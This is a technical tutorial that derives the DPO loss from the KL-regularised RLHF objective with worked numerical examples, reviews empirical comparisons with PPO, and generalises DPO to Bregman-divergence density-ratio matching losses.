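# Direct Preference Optimization and Its Bregman-Divergence Generalisations: Density-Ratio Matching Losses That Preserve the Optimal Policy

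## What preference training aims at: the optimal policy

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked one response as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced it as a replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a separate model to score responses and then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. DPO uses a single supervised loss instead. Many variants of that loss followed. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae et al., 2025) recast DPO as estimating a ratio of probabilities. It showed that many other estimators of that ratio, one for each suitable convex function, have the same ideal solution as DPO, which is the optimal policy of the RLHF problem.

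DPO is still regularly used, mostly in open models. In *Lecture 6* of an online course on post-training, Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nemotron 3 among the recent models that used DPO or a closely related method. He thinks DPO produces a solid model but not the best one, and that most laboratories have the engineers to run a method that can produce better models.

### Policies and preference pairs

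A language model is a *policy* $\pi$ that assigns a probability $\pi(y|x)$ to every possible response $y$ given a prompt $x$. The model generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. The symbol $\pi_\theta$ denotes the policy being trained, with adjustable parameters $\theta$.

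Preference training normally starts from a model already fine-tuned on examples of good responses (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). A frozen copy of that model serves as the *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The trainable policy starts as an identical copy and should not move too far from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

A *preference pair* consists of a prompt, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (w for winner, l for loser). For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank four to nine responses to each prompt, and broke each ranking into pairs. The contractors agreed about 73% of the time, and only one contractor judged most comparisons, so a single pair is a noisy observation of what people prefer. Now the label usually comes from a strong model. Some pairs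 need no judge. The recipe in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) pairs a reasoning trace from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, on the theory that the gap in quality provides the training signal.

### From preferences to rewards: the Bradley-Terry model

To learn from such pairs one needs an assumption about where the labels come from. The usual choice is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which also underlies chess ratings. It gives each response a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and sets the probability that $y$ beats $y'$ to

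$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any real number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, each is preferred with probability $1/2$. In general, the difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds, so a response whose reward is higher by $\ln 2$ is preferred at odds of two to one.

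Preference probabilities depend only on the differences between rewards for the same prompt. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt therefore does not change them, even if the constant differs between prompts. Rafailov and colleagues show that such a shift also leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and DPO depends on this result.

The model is also restrictive because it forces odds to multiply. If B beats A at odds of two to one and C beats B at the same odds, then C must beat A at four to one. No reward function can fit labellers whose preferences run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A).

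### The two-stage route and its cost

RLHF starts by fitting a *reward model* $r_\phi$ to the pairs. This is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs one number. Training minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. This is the negative log-probability of the observed labels under Bradley-Terry. Then comes reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, classically proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Ordinary gradient descent on the score will not do, since a response is a string of discrete tokens and no gradient passes back through the act of sampling them.

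PPO needs four large models: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a critic. The critic estimates the final score of an unfinished response and must be trained throughout. In experiments on eight A100 GPUs in *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025), PPO used 41.43 GB of memory per GPU, while a variant that loads three models and trains only one used 27.5 GB.

*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that PPO must also generate every response token by token, a sequence of steps that more hardware cannot remove within one response, whereas DPO trains on existing responses. DPO needs only the policy and reference models, can process all the tokens of a response in parallel, and has computational requirements close to those of supervised fine-tuning. However, DPO cannot explore responses outside its fixed dataset.

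*Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) estimates that three passes over the data take 11.0 hours for supervised fine-tuning and 32.6 hours for DPO, both on one H100 GPU, and about 80 hours on two to four H100s for GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method without a critic. GRPO therefore uses roughly five to ten times the GPU-hours of DPO. *Olmo 3* (2025) also reports less time for DPO, though its figures are less directly comparable. A full sweep of DPO learning rates took about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs per job, while reinforcement learning for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about five days, and later another 21 days on 224 GPUs. Much of that reinforcement learning relied on answers that a program can check, and the developers extended it because the model kept improving.

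Preference training uses little compute next to pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues used 60 petaflop/s-days on reinforcement learning for their 175-billion-parameter model, about twelve times the 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning but less than 2% of the 3,640 for pretraining. Avoiding complexity was probably as strong a motive for DPO as saving compute. The same team found that training a full-size reward model could be unstable, and used one with 6 billion parameters instead.

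### The KL-regularised objective and its optimum

If reinforcement learning maximised the score alone, the policy would drift towards responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the scores mean little. It might also collapse onto one high-scoring answer per prompt. The objective therefore includes a penalty for departing from the reference policy, and the measure of departure is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*:

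$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence of the policy from the reference is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of each response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. It is large when the policy puts much of its probability on responses that the reference rarely produces, and infinite when the policy can produce a response that the reference never produces.

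With this penalty the aim of training becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The positive number $\beta$ sets how much reward the objective subtracts per unit of divergence from the reference policy. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy near the reference, and a small $\beta$ lets it move far away for a modest gain in reward.

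This problem has an exact solution, the *optimal policy*:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}{Z(x)}.$$

The proof is short and is the first step in deriving DPO. The optimal policy gives each response its reference probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Lambert, in *Lecture 10* of the same course, calls this the "reward-tilted reference". A response with zero probability under the reference stays at zero, however high its reward.

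The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is the sum of the tilted probabilities over every possible response. A language model has too many possible responses to add up, so the formula describes the optimal policy but doesn't give a practical way to compute it.

Some current training has a different target. Lambert notes that several 2026 recipes for reasoning models and agents, including GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no KL penalty to a reference, and that rewards a program can verify are much less prone to over-optimisation than a learned reward model. Without the penalty, $\beta$ is zero and the formula above is undefined. DPO and the ratio-matching losses assume the penalty is present.

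### Three responses, worked through

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, $\ln 2$ and $\ln 4$ (about 0, 0.693 and 1.386), so the most likely response under the reference policy has the lowest reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, B is preferred to A with probability 2/3, C to A with probability 4/5, and C to B with probability 2/3.

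At $\beta = 1$ the multipliers $\exp(r/\beta)$ are 1, 2 and 4. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, which sum to $Z = 1.9$. Dividing each product by $Z$ gives the optimal policy.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Reward | 0 | ln 2 | ln 4 |
| Optimal policy, β = 2 | 0.378 | 0.320 | 0.302 |
| Optimal policy, β = 1 | 0.263 | 0.316 | 0.421 |
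| Optimal policy, β = 0.5 | 0.102 | 0.245 | 0.653 |

At $\beta = 1$, always answering C, the response with the highest reward, gives a reward of 1.386 and a penalty of $\ln(1/0.2) = 1.609$, for a total of −0.223. This is worse than keeping the reference policy, which scores 0.485. The optimal policy has an average reward of 0.803 and a penalty of 0.161, for a total of 0.642, which is higher than the total for any other distribution over the three responses.

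Halving $\beta$ to 0.5 squares the multipliers, to 1, 4 and 16, and C's share rises from 0.421 to 0.653.

The row for $\beta = 2$ holds a surprise. A is still the most probable response, although people prefer C to A four times out of five. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, give the general rule:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\pi^*(y_l|x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)} + \frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

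For C against A the right-hand side is $-0.916 + 1.386/\beta$, which is negative whenever $\beta$ exceeds about 1.51. Yang and colleagues treat this as a hidden weakness in DPO's foundations and propose an extra constraint to rule it out. They also accept that such a policy is the correct trade-off under the RLHF objective, so any objection to the $\beta = 2$ row seems better directed at the objective or the choice of $\beta$. "Optimal" here means the best balance of reward against divergence for a given $\beta$, and an optimal policy may not rank responses as people do.

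### What it means to preserve the optimum

A training loss assigns a number to every policy, and training adjusts the policy to lower that number. A loss is *optimum-preserving* if $\pi^*$ is the policy with the lowest number when preference data is unlimited and the model can represent any distribution.

In the three-response example, unlimited data means that the loss reflects the exact win rates of 2/3, 4/5 and 2/3, and unlimited capacity means that training can set the three probabilities freely. An optimum-preserving loss with $\beta = 1$ then has its only minimum at (0.263, 0.316, 0.421). Another loss might have its minimum at (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). That policy could be good, and users might even prefer it, but it would not solve the stated problem, and $\beta$ would no longer be the weight on the divergence penalty.

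The target policy depends on the reference policy, $\beta$ and who supplied the labels. Two optimum-preserving losses have the same target only if all three match, so an experiment that runs one loss at $\beta = 0.1$ and another at $\beta = 0.01$ changes the target as well as the loss.

All of this concerns the minimiser of a loss. The model that a training run produces differs from that minimiser because it comes from a finite dataset, a network of limited size and an optimiser stopped after a few passes. Kim and colleagues prove their optimality theorem "under sufficient model capacity", and write that real training often misses the optimum because capacity is limited and optimisation imperfect. This is their argument for having a family of losses. If every run reached the shared optimum, the choice of loss would make no difference to the final model. Since runs fall short, the shape of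 the loss affects where they end up. The guarantee cannot help anyone choose between two members of the family, because both have it.

DPO training can converge and still lower a model's benchmark scores. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, a network that routes each token through a few of its many sub-networks. When its developers first applied DPO, training converged, but the model scored lower on benchmarks than the checkpoint it had started from. Benchmark accuracy is not the reward in the objective, so even a perfect minimiser could in principle do this. The same recipe did not cause this drop in a dense model, which has no such routing. The developers suspected the mechanism that spreads tokens evenly across the sub-networks, which they had configured for much higher learning rates. They switched it off during DPO, leaving the DPO loss and its minimiser unchanged. After that,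 according to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, DPO improved helpfulness and response quality while preserving reasoning.

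## Deriving the DPO loss step by step

The formula for the optimal policy contains an unobserved reward and an intractable factor $Z(x)$. To train towards that policy without needing either, Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy. They then substitute this expression into the Bradley-Terry model, where $Z(x)$ cancels.

### Proving the formula for the optimal policy

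Fix one prompt $x$. The expected reward and the KL penalty are both averages over responses drawn from $\pi$, so they fit under one expectation (turning the penalty's fraction over changes its minus sign to a plus):

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) + \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}{\pi(y|x)}\right].$$

Now take out a factor of $-\beta$, turning the fraction back, and write $r/\beta$ as $\log\exp(r/\beta)$, which lets it join $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the denominator:

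$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}\right].$$

The new denominator is nearly a probability distribution, except that it sums to $Z(x)$ over all responses instead of to one. It therefore equals $Z(x)\,\pi^*(y|x)$. Splitting off the logarithm of $Z(x)$, which is the same for every response, gives

$$\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

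The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$ (Gibbs' inequality). So $\pi^*$ is the only maximiser, and the maximum is $\beta\log Z(x)$.

In the three-response example at $\beta=1$, $Z$ was 1.9, and $\ln 1.9 = 0.642$ matches the optimal policy's total. Every other policy scores lower by $\beta$ times its divergence from $\pi^*$. The reference policy scores 0.157 lower, and always answering C scores 0.865 lower.

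The derivation up to this point was known before DPO appeared in 2023, and DPO's contribution begins with the next step. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) had already given the same formula and interpreted the reference policy as a prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the evidence, and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. Under this interpretation, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty approximates the posterior.

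### The reward in terms of the policy

Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log Z(x) + \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

This looks like poor progress, since $Z(x)$ is still there. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same in both:

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}.$$

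At $\beta=1$, the optimal policy moves the probability of C from 0.2 to 0.421, a log-ratio of 0.744, and that of A from 0.5 to 0.263, a log-ratio of −0.642. Adding $\ln 1.9$ to each log-ratio recovers the rewards, 1.386 and 0. This term cancels when we subtract one reward from the other, so the difference between the log-ratios is also 1.386, or $\ln 4$.

The cancellation requires both responses to answer the same prompt. If they answered different prompts $x$ and $x'$, the factors $Z(x)$ and $Z(x')$ would remain, and DPO could not use the comparison.

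### From the Bradley-Terry model to the loss

Substituting the reward difference into the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of a label in terms of two policies and no reward:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right).$$

The optimal policy is unknown, so DPO puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in its place and looks for the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. The *margin* of a pair is the quantity inside the brackets with $\pi_\theta$ substituted:

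$$u = \beta\,(\ell_w-\ell_l),\qquad \ell_i=\log\pi_\theta(y_i|x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i|x)\quad(i=w,l).$$

The DPO loss is the average negative log-probability of the labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(u)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\log(1+e^{-u})\big].$$

This is the same loss that RLHF uses to fit its reward model, with $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ replacing the reward model's score. This scaled log-ratio is the policy's *implicit reward*, and the margin is the difference between two implicit rewards. Lambert (2025) remarks in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that DPO fits a reward model whose optimal policy is available in closed form, although people often think of it as training a policy directly.

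Training starts with $\pi_\theta=\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so every margin is zero and every pair has a loss of $\ln 2$, about 0.693. A first logged loss far from that value usually points to a bug.

With unlimited data, the loss has its minimum at the optimal policy. In the example, four fifths of the labels for C and A name C as the winner. If $u$ is the margin of C over A, the average loss on those labels is

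$$-0.8\log\sigma(u) - 0.2\log\sigma(-u),$$

which is lowest where $\sigma(u)=0.8$, at $u=\ln 4$. By the same reasoning, the best margin of B over A is $\ln 2$. At $\beta=1$ the first margin requires $\pi(C)/\pi(A)$ to be four times its reference value of 0.4, or 1.6, and the second requires $\pi(B)/\pi(A)$ to be twice 0.6, or 1.2. Since the three probabilities sum to one, A must have $1/(1+1.2+1.6)=0.263$, which is its probability under the optimal policy, and B and C follow. Nobody had to compute $Z$.

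The required margin does not depend on $\beta$, but the policy change needed to reach it does. At $\beta=0.1$, a common setting, a margin of $\ln 4$ requires multiplying the probability ratio of C to A by $4^{10}$, or about a million. That would be an extreme change for one-word answers, but over responses of several hundred tokens it averages a few per cent per token.

Rafailov and colleagues also derive a version for full rankings. It uses the Plackett-Luce model, in which a labeller repeatedly picks the best of the remaining responses, choosing each with probability proportional to $\exp(r)$. The factor $Z(x)$ cancels at every pick, and with two responses the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. According to Lambert, practitioners use this version far less than the pairwise one. *DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the KL-penalised objective, the model of human choice and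 the log-loss as separate parts, each of which has alternatives. Some of the resulting losses have a different minimiser from DPO's.

### The gradient, and what one update does

Gradient descent needs the derivative of the loss with respect to the parameters $\theta$. By the chain rule it is the derivative with respect to $u$ times the derivative of $u$. Since $\sigma'(u)=\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$ and $1-\sigma(u)=\sigma(-u)$, the first factor is

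$$\frac{d}{du}\big[-\log\sigma(u)\big] = -\frac{\sigma'(u)}{\sigma(u)} = -\sigma(-u).$$

In the second factor the reference probabilities disappear, because the reference policy is frozen. The result is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-u)\,\nabla_\theta\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big)\Big].$$

Descent moves against the gradient, so the inner bracket raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$. The factor $\sigma(-u)$ is DPO's *pair weight*. It is near one when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly by a wide margin, one half when it is indifferent, and near zero when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. (Anyone checking this against the original paper should use its Section 4. The appendix prints $u$ with its sign reversed, which would give the largest weight to the pairs that the model already ranks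 correctly.)

For the pair with C as winner and A as loser, the weight is $\sigma(0)=0.5$ at initialisation and $\sigma(-\ln 4)=0.2$ once the margin reaches its target of $\ln 4$. The labels are noisy, and one in five has A as the winner. For that label, the margin is $-\ln 4$ and the weight is 0.8. Four gradient terms with weight 0.2 cancel one with weight 0.8 in the opposite direction, so the average gradient is zero and the policy stops changing. If the dataset contained only the majority label, nothing would balance the 0.2, and the margin would keep growing past $\ln 4$.

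Suppose the policy stores one adjustable score per response and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax (exponentiate, then divide by the total). At $\beta=1$ and a learning rate of 1, the first step on this pair adds 0.5 to C's score and subtracts 0.5 from A's. The probabilities of A, B and C go from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.325, 0.322 and 0.353. B gains a little probability even though it was not in the pair. The margin is now 1, so the pair's weight at the next step is 0.269.

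A language model uses the same parameters for every response, so an update that lowers $y_l$ may also lower a similar $y_w$. Dividing both probabilities by ten leaves $u$ and the loss unchanged, because the loss depends only on the difference. Lambert reports that the probabilities of both responses often fall, with the rejected one falling further, and that the practical effect of this is not well understood. So although the gradient has one term that raises $y_w$ and one that lowers $y_l$, we cannot infer from this how each probability will change during training.

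Rafailov and colleagues support the claim that the weight matters with an *unlikelihood* baseline, which raises $\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)$ and lowers $\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)$ without the weight. On summarisation prompts, the resulting model produced little except repetitions of the word "when". This suggests that the weight matters but doesn't isolate its effect, because the unlikelihood loss also lacks a reference policy and a lower bound. The loss falls without limit as the probability of a rejected response approaches zero.

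### Rewards that differ by a function of the prompt

The substitution requires the implicit reward to be $\beta$ times the log-ratio of two probability distributions, whereas a separate reward model can assign any numbers. DPO might therefore be unable to represent some preferences that a reward model could fit.

Rafailov and colleagues show that the reward form $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$ can represent every equivalence class of rewards, provided the policy is unrestricted. Two rewards are equivalent if they differ only by a function $f(x)$ of the prompt. Equivalent rewards give the same Bradley-Terry probabilities and the same optimal policy, so recovering any one reward in a class is enough. The optimal policy is unchanged because adding $f(x)$ to the reward multiplies both $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp(r/\beta)$ and its normaliser $Z(x)$ by $\exp(f(x)/\beta)$, which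 cancels.

Each class contains exactly one reward of the form DPO needs. Subtracting $\beta\log Z(x)$ from any member of the class gives that reward, which by the inversion above equals $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. In the example, the rewards 0, 0.693 and 1.386 become −0.642, 0.051 and 0.744.

Each class of rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt contains only one reward of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. If $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $\beta\log(\pi'/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ differ by $f(x)$, then $\pi'=\pi\exp(f(x)/\beta)$. Both distributions sum to one over the responses, so $\exp(f(x)/\beta)$ must be one and $f(x)$ must be zero. Each class therefore corresponds to exactly one policy, and restricting the reward to this form excludes no preferences that the Bradley-Terry model allows. The proof assumes that the reference policy gives every response a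 nonzero probability.

Implicit rewards are not comparable across prompts, because the implicit reward is the true reward minus $\beta\log Z(x)$, and that offset varies with the prompt. A response with an implicit reward of 0.7 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response with 0.2 on another.

### What drops out, and what the derivation assumes

The derivation removes the need for a reward model, sampling during training, and PPO's critic, or value network. Rafailov and colleagues relate the critic to $Z(x)$ by noting that subtracting $\beta\log Z(x)$ from the reward leaves the optimum of reinforcement learning unchanged, but without some such baseline the gradient estimates can be very noisy. A critic has to learn this baseline, whereas in DPO it cancels exactly within each pair. Lambert notes that the reference model need not stay in memory during training either, if one computes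 and stores its log-probabilities over the dataset beforehand.

The derivation assumes that the preference labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. If they don't, the loss still has a minimum, but the reward function implied by that minimum doesn't fully explain the labels.

It also assumes that comparisons in the data link every pair of responses, either directly or through a chain of other comparisons. Labels for only A and C would fix the ratio of C's probability to A's at 1.6 but leave B's probability free, so the policy (0.1, 0.74, 0.16) would have the same loss as the optimal one. Rafailov and colleagues recommend drawing the responses from the reference policy. If a public dataset came from an unavailable model, they first fine-tune a reference policy on the dataset's preferred responses to bring it closer to the distribution that produced the data.

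The remaining assumption is that the policy is flexible enough to reach $\pi^*$. The proof at the start of this section let $\pi$ take any value for each response separately. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) points out that a real network cannot do this, since it has far fewer parameters than there are prompts and responses. If some setting of its parameters expresses the true reward, DPO with unlimited data still finds the RLHF policy. Otherwise it finds the closest reward the network can express, where closeness depends on how often each pair occurs in the data. Two-stage RLHF also has limits, and *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) gives conditions under which each method produces the better policy, depending on whether the policy or the reward model is weaker.

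Yang and colleagues object to optimal policies that favour the rejected response. They also argue that the derivation assumes no such policies exist, and that DPO and RLHF pursue different objectives when they do. The algebra above does not need this assumption. At $\beta=2$ the optimal policy in the example favours A over C, but its margin for C over A is still $2\,[\log(0.302/0.2)-\log(0.378/0.5)]$, which is $\ln 4$, and $\sigma(\ln 4)$ is the correct win rate of 0.8. So DPO and RLHF have the same optimum here, whether or not that optimum is desirable.

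They also argue that training stalls when the reference policy strongly favours the rejected response, because the gradient is small. At initialisation the margin is zero and the weight is one half, however bad the reference is, so the argument fails there. Their concern is more valid later in training, because the weight shrinks as the margin grows. The margin measures progress relative to the reference, so a pair's weight can become small while the policy still favours the rejected response.

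### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO in 2023 on models of up to 6 billion parameters. In their cleanest experiment, GPT-2-large, a small language model, was given the first few words of a film review and had to continue it positively. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so they could measure reward and KL divergence exactly as they appear in the objective. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and formed all six pairs from each set. Across 22 training runs with different methods and penalty strengths, DPO obtained more reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO had access to the classifier.

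The second task was to summarise Reddit posts using the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. GPT-4 compared the results with human-written summaries. DPO won about 61% of comparisons and PPO 57%, both at a sampling temperature of zero, where the model always takes the most probable token. PPO got much worse at higher temperatures, but DPO did not. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% against human-written summaries and PPO 26%.

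Twenty-five volunteers, mostly Stanford students, compared DPO's summaries with PPO's as a check on GPT-4's judgements. They preferred DPO's in 58% of 272 judgements, which covered about 150 pairs of summaries, so the lead is only just clear of sampling error. GPT-4 chose DPO's over PPO's 54% of the time when its prompt specified a concise summary and 47% when it did not.

For dialogue, they trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset of 170,000 conversations. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose responses beat the dataset's preferred responses according to GPT-4. It did about as well as drawing 128 responses and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest, which is far too slow for normal use. The comparison with PPO was weak because the only PPO model tested was one that other people had released, and the team could not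 get it to outperform the base model. GPT-4 could also judge wrongly. When asked for 7 plus 2, the DPO model answered nine and then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method", and GPT-4 chose the dataset's preferred answer, which was 11.

Later comparisons have been less favourable to DPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied what PPO needs to work well, then tested both methods on tasks from dialogue to code generation. PPO outperformed DPO in every case. Lambert, reviewing several such studies, puts DPO and its variants "a hair behind" reinforcement learning, but adds that the choice among these algorithms matters far less than the starting model and the data.

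## Recasting DPO as ratio matching and deriving the Bregman family

DPO fits its margins by logistic regression, which is also the most common way to estimate the ratio of two probability distributions from samples. Kim and colleagues applied other ratio estimators to preference pairs and called the resulting family of losses Bregman Preference Optimization (BPO).

### Estimating a ratio from samples

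*Density-ratio estimation* starts from two sets of samples, one from a distribution with density $p_{\text{nu}}$ and one from a distribution with density $p_{\text{de}}$ (for numerator and denominator). The aim is to learn the function

$$r^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{nu}}(x)}{p_{\text{de}}(x)}.$$

Such ratios can be used, for example, to detect outliers or to correct for a training set that comes from a different population than the test set. One can estimate a ratio by estimating both densities and dividing, but Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori (2011), in *Density-ratio matching under the Bregman divergence*, advise against this in high dimensions because dividing by an estimate can magnify its error. If the true denominator is 0.02 and the estimate is 0.01, the error of 0.01 doubles the ratio.

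Logistic regression can estimate the density ratio without computing either density. It trains a classifier on equal numbers of samples from the two sets to predict which set each sample came from. If the classifier gives some $x$ a 20% chance of coming from the numerator set, the odds are 0.2 to 0.8, so the estimated ratio at $x$ is 0.25.

The Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) multiplies $p_{\text{de}}$ by a model $r(x)$ of the ratio and adjusts the model until the product is as close as possible to $p_{\text{nu}}$ in KL divergence. The product has to be a probability distribution, so KLIEP requires the average of $r$ over the denominator samples to be one.

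Least-squares importance fitting (LSIF) minimises the average squared error of the ratio itself. This looks like ordinary regression, except that nobody ever observes a value of $r^*$ to regress on. Expanding the square gets round the problem:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{de}}\big[(r-r^*)^2\big] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{de}}[r^2] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{de}}[r\,r^*] + \text{constant}.$$

The average of $r\,r^*$ over the denominator distribution is the sum of $p_{\text{de}}\,r^*\,r$, and $p_{\text{de}}\,r^* = p_{\text{nu}}$. So the middle term equals $\mathbb{E}_{\text{nu}}[r]$, the average of the model over the numerator samples, which we can compute. BPO uses the same step.

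### The Bregman divergence

Let $h$ be a differentiable and strictly convex function, one whose graph curves upwards everywhere. The *Bregman divergence* from $a$ to $b$ with *generator* $h$ is

$$B_h(a\,\|\,b) = h(a) - h(b) - h'(b)\,(a-b).$$

The divergence is the height of the graph of $h$ above its tangent at $b$, measured at $a$. A strictly convex graph lies above each of its tangents except at the point of contact, so the divergence is zero when $a=b$ and positive otherwise.

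If the true ratio is $a=0.25$ and the first guess is $b=1$, then with $h(t)=(t-1)^2$ the divergence is the squared difference, 0.5625. With $h(t)=t\log t-t$, the derivative $\log t$ is zero at $t=1$, so the divergence is $h(0.25)-h(1)=-0.597+1=0.403$. Swapping $a$ and $b$ leaves the first divergence unchanged but changes the second to 0.636. A Bregman divergence is therefore not a distance in general, and it matters which argument is the true ratio and which is the model's estimate.

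To compare two ratio functions, average the divergence over the denominator distribution:

$$D_h(r^*\|\,r) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{de}}\big[h(r^*) - h(r) - h'(r)(r^*-r)\big].$$

The term $h(r^*)$ does not depend on the model. The only other place where $r^*$ appears is $h'(r)\,r^*$, and the LSIF step turns its average into $\mathbb{E}_{\text{nu}}[h'(r)]$. What remains is

$$D_h(r^*\|\,r) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{de}}\big[h'(r)\,r - h(r)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{nu}}\big[h'(r)\big] + \text{constant},$$

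and samples suffice to estimate both averages. This works for every generator because the unknown ratio multiplies something that depends only on the model. A squared error between logarithms, $(\log r-\log r^*)^2$, has no such property. Its cross term contains $\log r^*$, which does not turn $p_{\text{de}}$ into $p_{\text{nu}}$.

### One framework for the older methods

Sugiyama and colleagues showed that the three methods above differ only in their generator. LSIF comes from $\tfrac12(t-1)^2$, KLIEP from $t\log t-t$ (with its constraint added), and logistic regression from $t\log t-(1+t)\log(1+t)$. They also introduced an estimator based on *Basu's power divergence*, with generator $(t^{1+\alpha}-t)/\alpha$. Its criterion is twice the LSIF criterion at $\alpha=1$ and tends to the KLIEP criterion as $\alpha$ approaches zero.

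The link with classification goes beyond logistic regression. *A scaled Bregman theorem with applications* (2016) reviews a result of Menon and Ong that applies to any estimate of a class probability. Converting the estimate into odds turns its error into a Bregman divergence between the true and estimated ratios, with a generator that follows from the one used for the classifier.

All these estimators have the same target, $r^*$, but Sugiyama and colleagues say the choice between them depends on whether the logistic model can represent the true ratio. If it can, logistic regression has the lowest large-sample variance among a broad class of estimators. If it cannot, they recommend KLIEP's approach.

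The second reason is outliers. They drew 300 samples from each of two distributions, replaced up to 30% of one set with draws from a contaminating distribution, and repeated this 100 times. With few outliers, KLIEP was more accurate than an unconstrained version of LSIF, as expected, because error was measured with KLIEP's own divergence. As the share of outliers grew, KLIEP's error rose quickly and LSIF's only mildly, though LSIF's results varied much more from run to run. They attribute the slower rise in error to a larger $\alpha$, which gives less weight to samples where the model ratio is below one.

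LSIF is not necessarily robust to mislabelled preference pairs, because in BPO each pair enters the loss in both orders, as the derivation below shows. If the ratio is below one in one order, it is above one in the other.

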